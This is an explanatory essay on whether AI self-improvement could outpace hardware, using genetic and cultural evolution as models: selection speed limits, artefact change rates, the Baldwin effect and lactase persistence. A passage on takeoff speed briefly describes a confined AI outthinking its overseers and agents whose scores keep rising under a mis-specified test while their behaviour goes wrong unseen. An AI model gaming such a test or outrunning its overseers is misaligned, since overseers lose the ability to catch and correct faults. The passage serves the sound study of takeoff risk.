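# Biological evolution as a model for AI self-improvement: can software outpace the hardware it runs on?

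## What the comparison says and who has made it

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. People often estimate how fast this could go by comparing it to the history of the human species. Human genes have changed little in the last 50,000 years, but in that time people went from stone tools to spaceflight, mostly by learning from one another and passing on what they learned. Many writers on advanced AI take this as evidence that abilities can improve much faster than the physical machinery they depend on. They add that an AI, unlike a person, could also redesign that machinery.

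The argument leans on two words from computing. Hardware is the physical system that does the computing: a brain in an animal, chips and data centres in AI. Software is what runs on the hardware and can change without anyone rebuilding it: learned skills and culture in humans, code and trained weights in AI. (Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned.) Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

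1. Genetic evolution, the change in inherited genes through variation and differences in reproduction, alters brains slowly.
2. Learning and cultural evolution, the change in knowledge, tools and practices that people pick up from one another and pass on, alter human abilities quickly, on brains that stay nearly the same.
3. AI software can likewise change quickly on a given stock of chips.
4. AI can also redesign the chips, whereas people have never redesigned their brains.
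5. So AI progress could exceed anything that human engineers manage.

The biological premises are the least controversial. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that cultural practices now spread faster than genes can, and Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* quotes Wood's summary: "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast." There is also some direct evidence that software can improve quickly on fixed hardware. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI models that a fixed number of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years. But human researchers drove most of that gain, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve software by itself. Redesigning chips has no biological precedent. The argument presents it as a contrast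 with biology, so biology can't support it.

The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion. Culture outpaced genes, but human engineering is part of culture, so an AI that only repeated the human feat would outpace natural selection, as engineers already do. To conclude that AI would outpace engineers, one must also assume that it can do engineering faster than people, more cheaply, or in far greater numbers. That may well be true, but the evidence has to come from facts about computers, not from human history.

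### Three claims that need different evidence

"Software outpaces hardware" can mean at least three things.

- **(a) Software outruns fixed hardware.** Skills or programs improve a great deal while the brain or the chips stay as they were. In AI the relevant evidence is algorithmic efficiency: how little compute, or calculation, a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It also matters whether efficiency would keep rising if the supply of chips for experiments stopped growing.
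- **(b) Software redesigns its hardware.** Here the evidence is the quality of the chips that AI has helped to design, measured against what engineers produce without it, and the time a factory needs to turn a new design into working chips.
- **(c) A slow outer optimiser produces a much faster inner one.** The outer optimiser is a search process such as evolution or training, and the inner one is the learning system it produces, which then searches on its own. This claim depends on how much AI systems learn after their training has ended and on whether they keep it.

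Any of these can hold without the others. A chip-layout program could keep producing better chips while its own code never changes. That would be hardware redesign without software progress. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, gives an example from nature in Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0* (2017). A mouse learns many things within its lifetime, far faster than mouse genes change. But mice have no language, so most of what a mouse learns dies with it. Although evolution has produced a fast learner, the abilities of mice still do not outpace their genes over the generations. Human history offers a precedent for (a) and (c) but not for (b).

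### Where the distinction fits badly

Hardware and software are fairly easy to separate on a computer, where an engineer can copy a model's weights from one machine to another without changing either machine's circuits. They are much harder to separate in a brain. Scientific American's excerpt from Tegmark defines human software as all the algorithms and knowledge a person uses to process sensory information and decide what to do. This knowledge is stored in the synapses, the connections between neurons, which Tegmark estimates can hold about 100 terabytes. Human DNA holds about one gigabyte, which Tegmark says is too little for a baby to be born speaking English. But synapses also do much of the brain's computing, so learning French physically changes the brain's hardware as well as its software.

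"Nearly the same brains" therefore has to mean the same genetic plan for building a brain, since the brains themselves differ depending on what each person has learned. People also can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. A teacher has to explain and demonstrate it, and the pupil's brain has to build its own version. The comparison understates what AI could do here, because a trained model can be copied exactly and with little effort.

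In other respects, though, the record of human culture overstates what software can do on hardware that really is fixed. People built modern civilisation using not only their brains but also writing, libraries and eventually computers, which store and process information outside the skull and can fairly be called extra hardware.

Hardware is the slow layer in biology, but in computing it has improved quickly for decades. In *Artificial Life*, an essay on the prospect of man-made organisms, Farmer and Belin (1991) estimated that computing power was growing roughly a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling about every two years. They thought hardware was much easier to forecast than software. They projected that a machine would have the raw power of a human brain by about 2025, and noted that a thousandfold error in their estimate of the brain's power would move the date by only twenty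 years. They expected software to hold up progress because it needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. There is therefore no reason to expect the ratio between the speeds of cultural and genetic evolution to hold between AI software and chips.

### Who added what

The contrast in rates is older than the computer. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter signed "Cellarius" to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. *Darwin Among the Machines* contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow progress of animals and plants. It also proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. Butler expected machines to become the superior race and called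 for their immediate destruction, though it is unclear how seriously he meant this. But in his account people breed the machines, which do not improve themselves. He granted that machines already helped to make other machines, but thought people would control their reproduction until they developed reproductive organs of their own, which he could hardly imagine.

The loop came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument doesn't rely on evolution, and it supplies the premise missing from the list above by defining the machine as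 better than human designers. It doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve. If each slightly better successor took far more effort to design than the last, the explosion would be slow. Growth equations are needed to work out whether it would speed up or stall. Good noted that a computer's basic pulses would probably be about a million times faster than the brain's, but that the machine would also need to do a great many things in parallel. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

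Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, connected machine self-improvement to evolution in *Mind Children* (1988). He describes culture as a second line of inheritance, which people generate and store outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living humans to carry it, but once machines can handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, cultural evolution can continue "without us, and without the genes that built us". Moravec treats AI as human culture itself, moved to a carrier without the old one's limits, rather than as something that resembles culture. If he is right, the rapid growth of culture is early data on AI self-improvement itself. This assumes that culture was limited mainly by its carrier, rather than by the difficulty of discovering new things.

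Farmer and Belin gave the most complete early version of the argument. They wrote that culture evolves quickly because people can pass on directly what they acquire in a lifetime, which is called Lamarckian inheritance, and because people innovate by conscious design, whereas genetic evolution has only random variation to work with. But culture depends on a brain that stays the same and can absorb only so much. Artificial organisms would remove that limit, because their "genome" would be a computer-readable file that humans, and later the organisms themselves, could edit. Farmer and Belin called this the Lamarckian evolution of hardware and expected a speed-up comparable to the one that came with culture, but they offered no calculation to support the comparison. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, credit Farmer and Belin's essay with anticipating evolution that AI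 agents direct themselves, and build a mathematical model in which such agents adapt fastest, provided that their learning is effective enough.

In *Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge offered a different explanation of the speed. Animal species mostly solve problems through natural selection, with the world serving as its own simulator. Humans run "what-if's in our heads" and, he wrote, solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. A computer that ran the same simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge cites no measurement for "thousands". A simulation is also only as good as its model of the world, and where the model is poor, someone has to run the experiment. Vinge also described how the runaway might never happen, with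 hardware improvement leveling off because nobody manages to automate the design work. His version thus depends on claim (b) in a way that Good's does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later returned to Good's question of rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, drawing part of his case from human ancestry.

Tegmark mainly contributed a vocabulary that is still used. Life 1.0 evolves both its hardware and its software. A bacterium swims toward sugar because its DNA specifies that routine, and it cannot learn another. Life 2.0 evolves its hardware but designs much of its software. A girl who learns she has a peanut allergy stops eating peanuts at once, while bacteria may need many generations to evolve resistance to a drug. Life 3.0 would design both its hardware and its software. Tegmark concedes that the boundaries are fuzzy and that people with pacemakers and artificial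 knees might count as Life 2.1.

By this definition, hardware redesign sets the third stage apart. Yet the economist Robin Hanson pointed out, in Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that the book has little about redesigning hardware and is mostly about AI that rewrites its own software. In its opening story, a system does this four times in five hours, without vast amounts of hardware. Hanson doubted that anyone would find a simple, general design that allowed this. He also argued that the human precedent suggests a slower pace. After people acquired general abilities to talk, reason and copy one another, they took roughly a million years to dominate the planet, which is quick for evolution but extremely slow for engineering. This objection seriously weakens any argument that infers directly from human history that a takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it,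 would take hours or days. It has less force against Vinge's version, which rests on how fast computers run.

### Why the speed matters

Societies have mostly made technology safe by learning from mistakes. Tegmark gives the example of fire, which people used long before they had fire extinguishers or fire departments. This method works if the early mistakes are survivable and people have time to correct them before the technology moves on. A fast takeoff would leave less time for correction. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, that automated AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. If a developer needed six months to find and fix a dangerous flaw in its models, the models would meanwhile make eighteen months' worth of progress at the old pace under Davidson's central estimate,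 and five years' worth under his upper one.

Vinge imagined a more extreme case, a confined AI that thinks a million times faster than its overseers. Ten minutes for them would be about nineteen years for the AI. Hanson replied to this kind of worry on Overcoming Bias that technology has usually advanced gradually, that waiting for concrete problems has usually been sensible, and that too much precaution does harm, as with nuclear power. He and Tegmark disagree largely because they expect different speeds. Hanson's advice is reasonable if takeoff lasts decades, but a takeoff of days would leave no time to follow it.

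Fast progress is easier to manage when the results can be checked quickly. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents reached it in about 88 hours, then took another 17 to formalise the proof and verify it by computer. Mathematics has an exact standard for a correct proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI is pursuing the goals its developers intended. In Lo and Zhao's model, when the test measures the wrong thing, extra search leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep rising. People who relied on those scores would have less time to catch the fault and would see no sign of it in the scores.

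## How fast genes and culture accumulate useful changes

The comparison depends on genetic evolution being slow. Fossils suggest that bodies usually change slowly, but they don't show whether strong enough selection could speed up evolution. Since the 1960s, population geneticists have tried to calculate its maximum speed in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

### How selection puts information into a genome

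DNA is written in four chemical letters, so specifying the letter at one site takes two bits. Suppose one letter at a site helps animals survive. Animals that carry it leave more offspring, so it becomes more common each generation until the whole population has it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, count this as two bits of stored information because the same letter would spread if the same population evolved again under the same conditions. At a site that doesn't affect survival, the letter depends on chance and would probably be different the second time.

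Their general formula compares the probability of each outcome *u* with selection, ψ(u), to its probability without selection, φ(u):

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)]

For the letter above, ψ is 1 and φ is 1/4, which gives two bits. Selection is often much weaker. If it shifts the odds of two variants from 50:50 to 60:40, the site holds only about 0.03 bits. But many traits depend on many sites, and a small bias at each can change the trait substantially. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues gave 1,000 sites the same small effect on a single trait. Each site held less than 0.1 bits, and the trait as a whole held 88 bits.

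A simpler way to measure the information in a genome is to count the sites where a change is harmful and allow two bits for each. Peck and Waxman (2025) do this for the human genome in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* The genome is about 700 megabytes, and small changes are harmful in at least 7% of it, which gives 49 megabytes, or about 80 average English books. Peck and Waxman call this estimate naive because the sites affect one another.

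They use the NK model to illustrate the problem. In this computer model of evolution, researchers can set how strongly the effect of one site depends on the others. If the sites are independent, selection improves them one after another until the population reaches the best possible genome. If every site affects every other, a bacterium-sized genome of 5 million sites stops evolving after only about 17 beneficial mutations, because the population has reached a local peak, where any single change makes things worse. Counting harmful changes would credit this genome with 10 million bits, even though nearly all of its letters are still the random ones it started with. The amount of information that selection can store therefore depends heavily on how much the parts of an organism interact, and most of the argument about selection's speed is about these interactions too.

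### The limit on speed

Selection works only through differences in how many offspring organisms leave. If they all left the same number, it would have nothing to act on. The statistician R. A. Fisher made this exact in 1930, in what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fitness, *f*, here means the rate at which an organism reproduces. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the theorem from a more general rule called the Price equation, but when there is no mutation the steps are short:

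1. A type that makes up a share *x* of this generation makes up a share *x f* / mean(*f*) of the next.
2. The next generation's mean fitness is therefore mean(*f*²) / mean(*f*).
3. Subtract this generation's mean fitness, and what remains is the gain: variance(*f*) / mean(*f*).

If half of a population has fitness 1.0 and the other half 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so mean fitness rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. A variance can't be negative, so without mutation mean fitness never falls. It stops rising once the fittest type in the original population has taken over, because there is no variance left.

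Mutation supplies new variation, but most mutations do harm, so they add a second, usually negative term to the equation, and mean fitness can fall. Harris describes "survival of the flattest", in which a population on a broad, low fitness peak outcompetes one on a tall, narrow peak because mutations sharply reduce the fitness of the second population's descendants. Experiments with viruses have supported this. Fisher's theorem therefore gives the speed of improvement from existing variation, but not how long the improvement can continue.

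In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura expressed the speed of genetic evolution in bits. If a population doubles each generation and half of the young die before they can breed, selection rules out half of the candidates. The answer to a yes-or-no question does the same, so the population can gain at most one bit. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar limit that he derived in 1995. If each mating pair has *N* offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. Four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. The limit applies to the total gain across all of the species' traits, from its immune system to its brain.

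Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* brought the limit into the AI debate. It says that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit of information per generation, and that most selection goes toward preserving information already there. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in a hundred million per generation. A genome with a hundred million letters that matter would therefore pick up about one new error in them each time an animal passed it on, and selection would have to remove these errors before it could add anything.

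### MacKay's faster limit

By the time Yudkowsky wrote, the physicist David MacKay had argued that sexual reproduction lets a population exceed the one-bit limit. In MacKay's 1999 model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a row of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the less fit half dies. If children differ from their parents only through mutation, the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. If children mix the genomes of two parents (recombination), it gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

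Recombination speeds up the gain of useful bits by restoring the variation that selection removes. If genomes of a million bits are set at random, the average individual has 500,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 500. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 400 good bits. Without recombination, the survivors' descendants are near copies of them, so after a few rounds everyone is much alike and further gains depend on new mutations. Recombination reshuffles the surviving bits and restores most of the spread, so the population can gain hundreds of bits again in the next generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, Worden puts MacKay's limit at about 10,000 bits per generation.

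Worden thinks the model doesn't apply to any real species, because fitness isn't a sum of separate contributions. A protein works only if it folds properly, and its fold depends on its whole sequence in a complicated way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, so their contributions multiply at the very least. In an eye or a brain, one wrong connection can make the rest useless.

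Worden gives the example of a fish that needs 40 bits of new design for an organ that senses electric fields. The organ would raise the fish's fitness by 20%. The chance of all 40 bits arising together is about one in a trillion, so the organ must evolve in stages, say ten stages of four bits, each worth 2% in fitness. By chance, about one fish in 16 has the right four bits for the first stage. With a 2% advantage, these fish need about 130 generations to become half of the population, and only then can the second stage properly begin. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to make an advantageous trait spread faster.

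The example assumes that each stage must finish before the next begins. That may be right for an electric sense organ, but variants with separate effects can all spread at the same time. Worden's point about multiplication is a serious difficulty only when one faulty part cancels the value of the rest. In the simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01, and selection still maintained information at 1,000 sites at once. Genetic surveys find that traits with many small contributions are common, so part of MacKay's picture is realistic, but nobody knows how much of the design of a new organ comes from such contributions.

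Hledík and colleagues replaced both limits with a more general one. The information that a population gains in a generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is now the size of the population and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies. In the case where half of the young die, *C* is exactly one bit, and the early limits said that the gain could not exceed *C*. The new limit is higher by a factor of about *N*, although a population can come close to it only if selection at each site is weak.

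Weak selection is more efficient because, even without selection, chance eventually carries one variant of a gene through the whole population. A slight advantage acting over many generations only has to change the odds of which variant that is. For a variant to spread through the population in a single generation, only its carriers could breed, and most of that selection would affect how fast the variant spreads rather than whether it does. Selection that strong stores one bit per unit of *C*, while very weak selection can store up to *N* bits.

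With an effective population of 10,000 and a *C* of 0.03, the formula allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was surely strong and inefficient, and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. The 600 bits are an upper limit, and nobody has measured how far below it real populations fall.

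Even so, the higher limit weakens Worden's argument that people have little new brain design, though he may well be right. He estimates that animal brains have evolved for about 100 million generations and gained at most a tenth of a bit in each, or 10 million bits in all. Human brains grew rapidly only in the last two million years, a small fraction of that time, so he concludes that at most a few percent of their design is new and that the rest is ordinary primate brain, enlarged. This follows if the old limit holds, but at 600 bits per generation, selection could have added 60 million bits in those two million years (100,000 generations of 20 years each), six times Worden's total for the whole brain.

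Even the generous ceiling is low compared with human learning. An average book contains about five million bits, going by Peck and Waxman's figures. A population gaining 600 bits per generation would need roughly 160,000 years to store that many, while a person can read the book in a few days. The comparison is loose because much of a book's text is redundant, a reader forgets most of it, and nobody has a measure of useful information that works equally well for genes and culture.

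### Measured rates in artefacts and animals

Researchers can directly compare only visible change. Biologists and anthropologists had long assumed that culture evolves faster than bodies, but Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found only anecdotal evidence for this. There were also anecdotes against it. Smiths made Japanese swords essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, while the beaks and bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next.

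Perreault, an anthropologist, collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature, most of them from North America. They include changes in the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots, the width of clay pipe stems and the length of Iroquois longhouses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals, some from living wild populations and some from fossils. He left out laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed.

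He expressed every rate in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, in a million years:

rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the beginning and the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If a type of arrowhead grew from 50 to 55 millimetres in 200 years, its rate would be about 480 darwins. Because the unit measures proportional change, researchers can use it to compare how fast pots and jawbones change.

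The raw averages were fairly close, at 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but they are misleading because a measured rate depends heavily on Δ*t*, the time between measurements. If a finch's beak grows and then shrinks again over a few years, yearly measurements will record two fast changes, but measurements taken only at the start and end will record almost none. Bodies also tend to settle near a size that works, so the change divided by Δ*t* gets smaller as Δ*t* gets longer. Perreault found the same pattern in artefacts. It partly explains why culture seems to have sped up in recent centuries, since archaeologists can date recent objects more precisely and so measure change over shorter intervals.

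To correct for this, he plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its time interval and fitted separate lines to the artefacts and the animals, so that he could compare the two at equal intervals. The model also accounted for groups of rates that came from the same study.

| Time between measurements | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts | Artefact rate ÷ animal rate |
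|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 |

Culture changes faster than genes do, and its lead grows with time. Over a thousand years, it is about six times faster. Extrapolating both trends to 50,000 years raises that factor to only about 12.

Because many of the animals in the sample live for only a few months or years, Perreault also calculated the change per generation. He took a human generation as 20 years and left out the fossils, whose generation times he could not estimate well. This comparison comes closer to measuring how fast people would have changed with genes alone. In his fitted values, culture changed roughly 35 to 40 times as fast as biological evolution over intervals between a year and a thousand years. The figure is rough because the error margins printed for this fit do not agree with its significance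 levels. He argues that culture lets people adapt about as quickly as a short-lived species while keeping the long childhood and large brain of a long-lived one.

Factors of 6 and 40 are far below the "thousands" that Vinge suggested for the speed of human problem-solving relative to natural selection. Much of the gap arises because Vinge and Perreault compared different things. Vinge compared the time taken to solve a problem, whereas Perreault's darwins measure change in an object's dimensions, whether or not the object became more useful. Perreault also had to follow one kind of object through time, so when guns replaced bows, the series of arrowheads ended. His data therefore leave out the invention of new kinds of things, which accounts for most of the progress from stone tools to spaceflight.

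Perreault thinks his sample probably understates how fast culture changes over short periods. When the pottery at a site changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters had a new idea or new people moved in, so such cases tend to drop out of the sample. Some of the fast short-term biological changes, meanwhile, may have come from animals growing differently in different conditions, with no genetic change. Both problems would make the true gap between cultural and genetic rates of change wider than the measured one, though no one knows by how much.

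The sample also provides little evidence about modern technology. A team led by the biologist Armand Leroi later compared how fast animals and modern culture evolve, but according to Inside Science it could not get suitable data on computers or mobile phones. Leroi said computers would almost certainly evolve very fast compared with living things. Perreault objected that the animals had generations of about a year, and again wanted a comparison with a species that breeds as slowly as people do.

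Good evidence supports the claim that culture outpaces genes, but how much faster it is depends on what one measures. For ordinary artefacts, culture changes about one to forty times as fast. Larger ratios may be right for inventions or knowledge, but they depend on someone's judgment of which biological and cultural steps are equal.

### How learning can steer genes

Learning also affects which genes succeed. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that a skill that animals first have to learn can become innate over many generations. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that nothing an animal learns gets into its genes, so the process only resembles Lamarckian inheritance. Suppose a behaviour needs many genes, and having only some of them is normally useless. If an animal with a partial set can learn the rest of the behaviour, that set becomes valuable,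 and selection can start to favour it.

The best-known demonstration is a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987). Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene comes in three forms. Form 1 makes the connection, form 0 leaves it out, and form "?" puts in a switch that the organism can set for itself. Of the roughly one million possible networks, only the one with all 20 connections is useful. Nineteen correct connections are worth no more than none, so without learning, selection cannot favor organisms that are closer to the complete network.

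Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, set out the remaining rules. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are "?". Each organism has up to 1,000 guesses, and in each guess it sets all of its switches at random. If it hits on the right network at guess *g*, it stops, and its fitness is

1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1000)

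An organism born with the right network has a fitness of 20. One that finds it at guess 500 has a fitness of 10.5. One that never finds it, including any organism with even one 0, has a fitness of 1. An organism's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to its fitness. Each child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other, but it does not inherit the switch settings its parents guessed.

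At the start, the chance that an organism is born with all 20 connections correct is about one in a trillion. Only about three organisms in the first thousand have no wrong genes (0s), and those three still have to guess well. But when one succeeds, it has many more offspring than its neighbours, so the genes that made success possible spread. In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the wrong genes had disappeared well before generation 50. They reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They concluded that in a search this hard, a guess by a living organism, which takes far less time and fewer resources, can help almost as much as the birth and testing of a new organism.

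Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, later showed that a sexual population can solve the task without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up a perfect set of genes as soon as one appeared. Santos and colleagues calculated that an organism with the perfect set would have an average of 20/19 perfect children, slightly more than one, so the set would tend to spread. In 14 out of 100 runs without learning, it took over the population in under 150 generations. But they made the task easier by starting with half of the genes correct instead of a quarter.

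Fontanari and Santos found another gap. In the original run the "?" genes stayed common, so the organisms were still learning the network rather than being born with it. The run showed, unsurprisingly, that selection favours learners, but it did not show that a learned skill becomes innate. So Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation many times, each time until all the organisms were identical. From the original starting point, the fully innate network took over in about 17% of runs with learning. Without learning, they estimated the chance at about one in ten million. This very large difference strongly supports the idea, despite the gap in the original evidence. But the change was slow. The organisms picked up the skill within the first few dozen generations, while the successful runs took about 2,000 generations on average to make it fully innate.

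Learning can also become too good to have this effect. An organism with five switches needs about 32 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness above 19, almost as high as if it had been born with the network. Selection in this model therefore only weakly favours replacing the last few switches with fixed genes. Fontanari and Santos found that a skill was most likely to become innate when organisms had about 250 guesses, compared with 1,000 in the original, and that more guesses made this less likely. Yet selection on individuals favoured those with more guesses.

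It is uncertain how often the Baldwin effect occurs in nature. Santos and colleagues wrote in 2014 that there seemed to be no clear empirical evidence for it. Hinton and Nowlan called their own case extreme and unrealistic, and conceded that biologists have little need of the effect if most traits can evolve by small useful steps. Fontanari and Santos doubt that many traits are useless until complete. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation does establish that learning could guide genetic evolution without Lamarckian inheritance.

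Hinton and Nowlan also explain why it would be so difficult for an animal to write a learned skill directly into its DNA. The animal would have to work backwards from the skill to the genetic changes that would produce it after years of growth and learning. Development is so complicated and depends so much on chance that this calculation is very hard even when the desired result is known.

### Milk and the gene that followed it

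Human culture has changed human genes in at least one well-studied case. Babies digest lactose, the main sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase. Most mammals, including most people, make much less lactase after weaning. About 35% of people worldwide keep making it as adults, according to *Adaptation to milking agropastoralism in Chilean goat herders*. This trait, called lactase persistence, is especially common in northern Europe and among groups in East Africa and the Middle East that have traditionally herded animals and drunk their milk.

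In Europeans, lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, is associated with a change to a single DNA letter near the lactase gene. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, report that this change was very rare or absent in ancient DNA from early farmers in central Europe, and that it would hardly have helped people without a supply of fresh milk. So dairying probably came first and made the change useful, an interaction biologists call gene–culture coevolution. Lactase persistence evolved separately at least five times in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

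*Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* (Gerbault, Moret and colleagues, 2009) compares the dairying hypothesis for the European pattern with a rival explanation, in which milk helped people in the far north absorb calcium because they had too little sunshine to make enough vitamin D. Sunlight would then explain why selection was stronger in some places than in others. Culture would still be part of the cause, because people had to keep animals and drink their milk.

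Estimates of how strongly selection favored lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk as an adult, vary widely. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* uses DNA from Finnish people to estimate a selection coefficient of 0.025 (plausible range 0.003 to 0.19), meaning that carriers had roughly 2.5% more surviving children than other people. It dates the mutation to about 11,200 years ago (range 1,500 to 64,900). An earlier study had put the coefficient between 0.09 and 0.19 and the mutation much later. DNA from skeletons narrows the dates better than DNA from living people. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* reports that 72% of people in medieval Germany had the trait, about the same as today, and places the period of selection between 3000 BC and AD 1200.

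The lower estimate fits those dates fairly well. Suppose the new letter began in 1% of gene copies, one copy was enough to digest milk, and carriers had a 2.5% advantage. It would then take a little over 200 generations, or about 4,300 years, for 72% of people to have the trait. With an advantage between 9% and 19%, it would still take roughly 30 to 60 generations, or 600 to 1,200 years.

A farmer could learn to milk a cow from a neighbour in one season. The matching change in the body took at least dozens of generations, and probably a couple of hundred, even though it only kept an existing gene for digesting milk working after childhood. Culture did alter its hardware, the human body, but nobody chose the change and it happened at the speed of genetic evolution. Dairy farming made the change useful, and it then spread only as fast as families who had it could have more surviving children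 than others.

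## Whether humans pulled ahead through better brains or through culture

One gene explains most of a small ability like digesting milk, but it is much harder to say whether genes or culture put people so far ahead of the other apes. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about six million years ago. Since then, brains in the human line have grown to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people have built the technology to land on the Moon.

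How humans pulled ahead of other animals affects how far we should expect AI to pull ahead of humans. If people got ahead because each of them thinks better than a chimpanzee, then fairly modest improvements to a mind can bring enormous power, and an AI that kept improving its own mind might repeat the human leap several times. If people instead got ahead because they began to learn from one another and keep what they learned, that is a change a species can make only once. A slightly smarter AI would then be a useful new member of a civilisation that already shares its knowledge, with no obvious way to leave everyone else behind.

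### The case for brains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a mind gains when it spends its ability on improving itself. He looks for evidence in human ancestry, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection improved brains blindly, one mutation at a time, and its method stayed the same throughout.
2. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the one before, the later stages of human evolution would have taken far longer than the earlier ones. They did not. About 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor that walked upright, and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.
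3. So a steady effort produced steady gains.
4. An AI that improved itself would make a growing effort, because each gain would help it find the next. Its progress should therefore speed up.

He adds that people have made all their progress since the invention of farming without using any of it to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains to get more computers and better algorithms.

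The dates in step 2 prove little by themselves, because nobody knows how much cleverer *Homo erectus* was than *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky concedes this and instead judges the overall record by eye. Brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which matters for speech, all seem to change at a steady or slightly rising pace.

He has firmer evidence from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if improvements to the brain had quickly become less valuable,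 brain evolution would have nearly stopped. It continued, so the improvements must still have raised the number of surviving children considerably.

The number of surviving children is an imperfect measure of ability, though. If people preferred mates who seemed even slightly cleverer than their rivals, a tiny gain in ability could lead to many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this weakens the inference to AI but doesn't say by how much.

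Selection on brains may also have grown stronger over time, since human ancestors who relied on intelligence to survive probably competed more and more on brainpower. Steady progress would then have required increasing amounts of selection. Yudkowsky replies that stronger selection can speed up the evolution of a complicated organ only to a limited extent because, as with Worden's electric fish, each stage must spread before the next can evolve. And the human brain looks mostly like an enlarged ape brain rather than a new organ, as Worden also thought.

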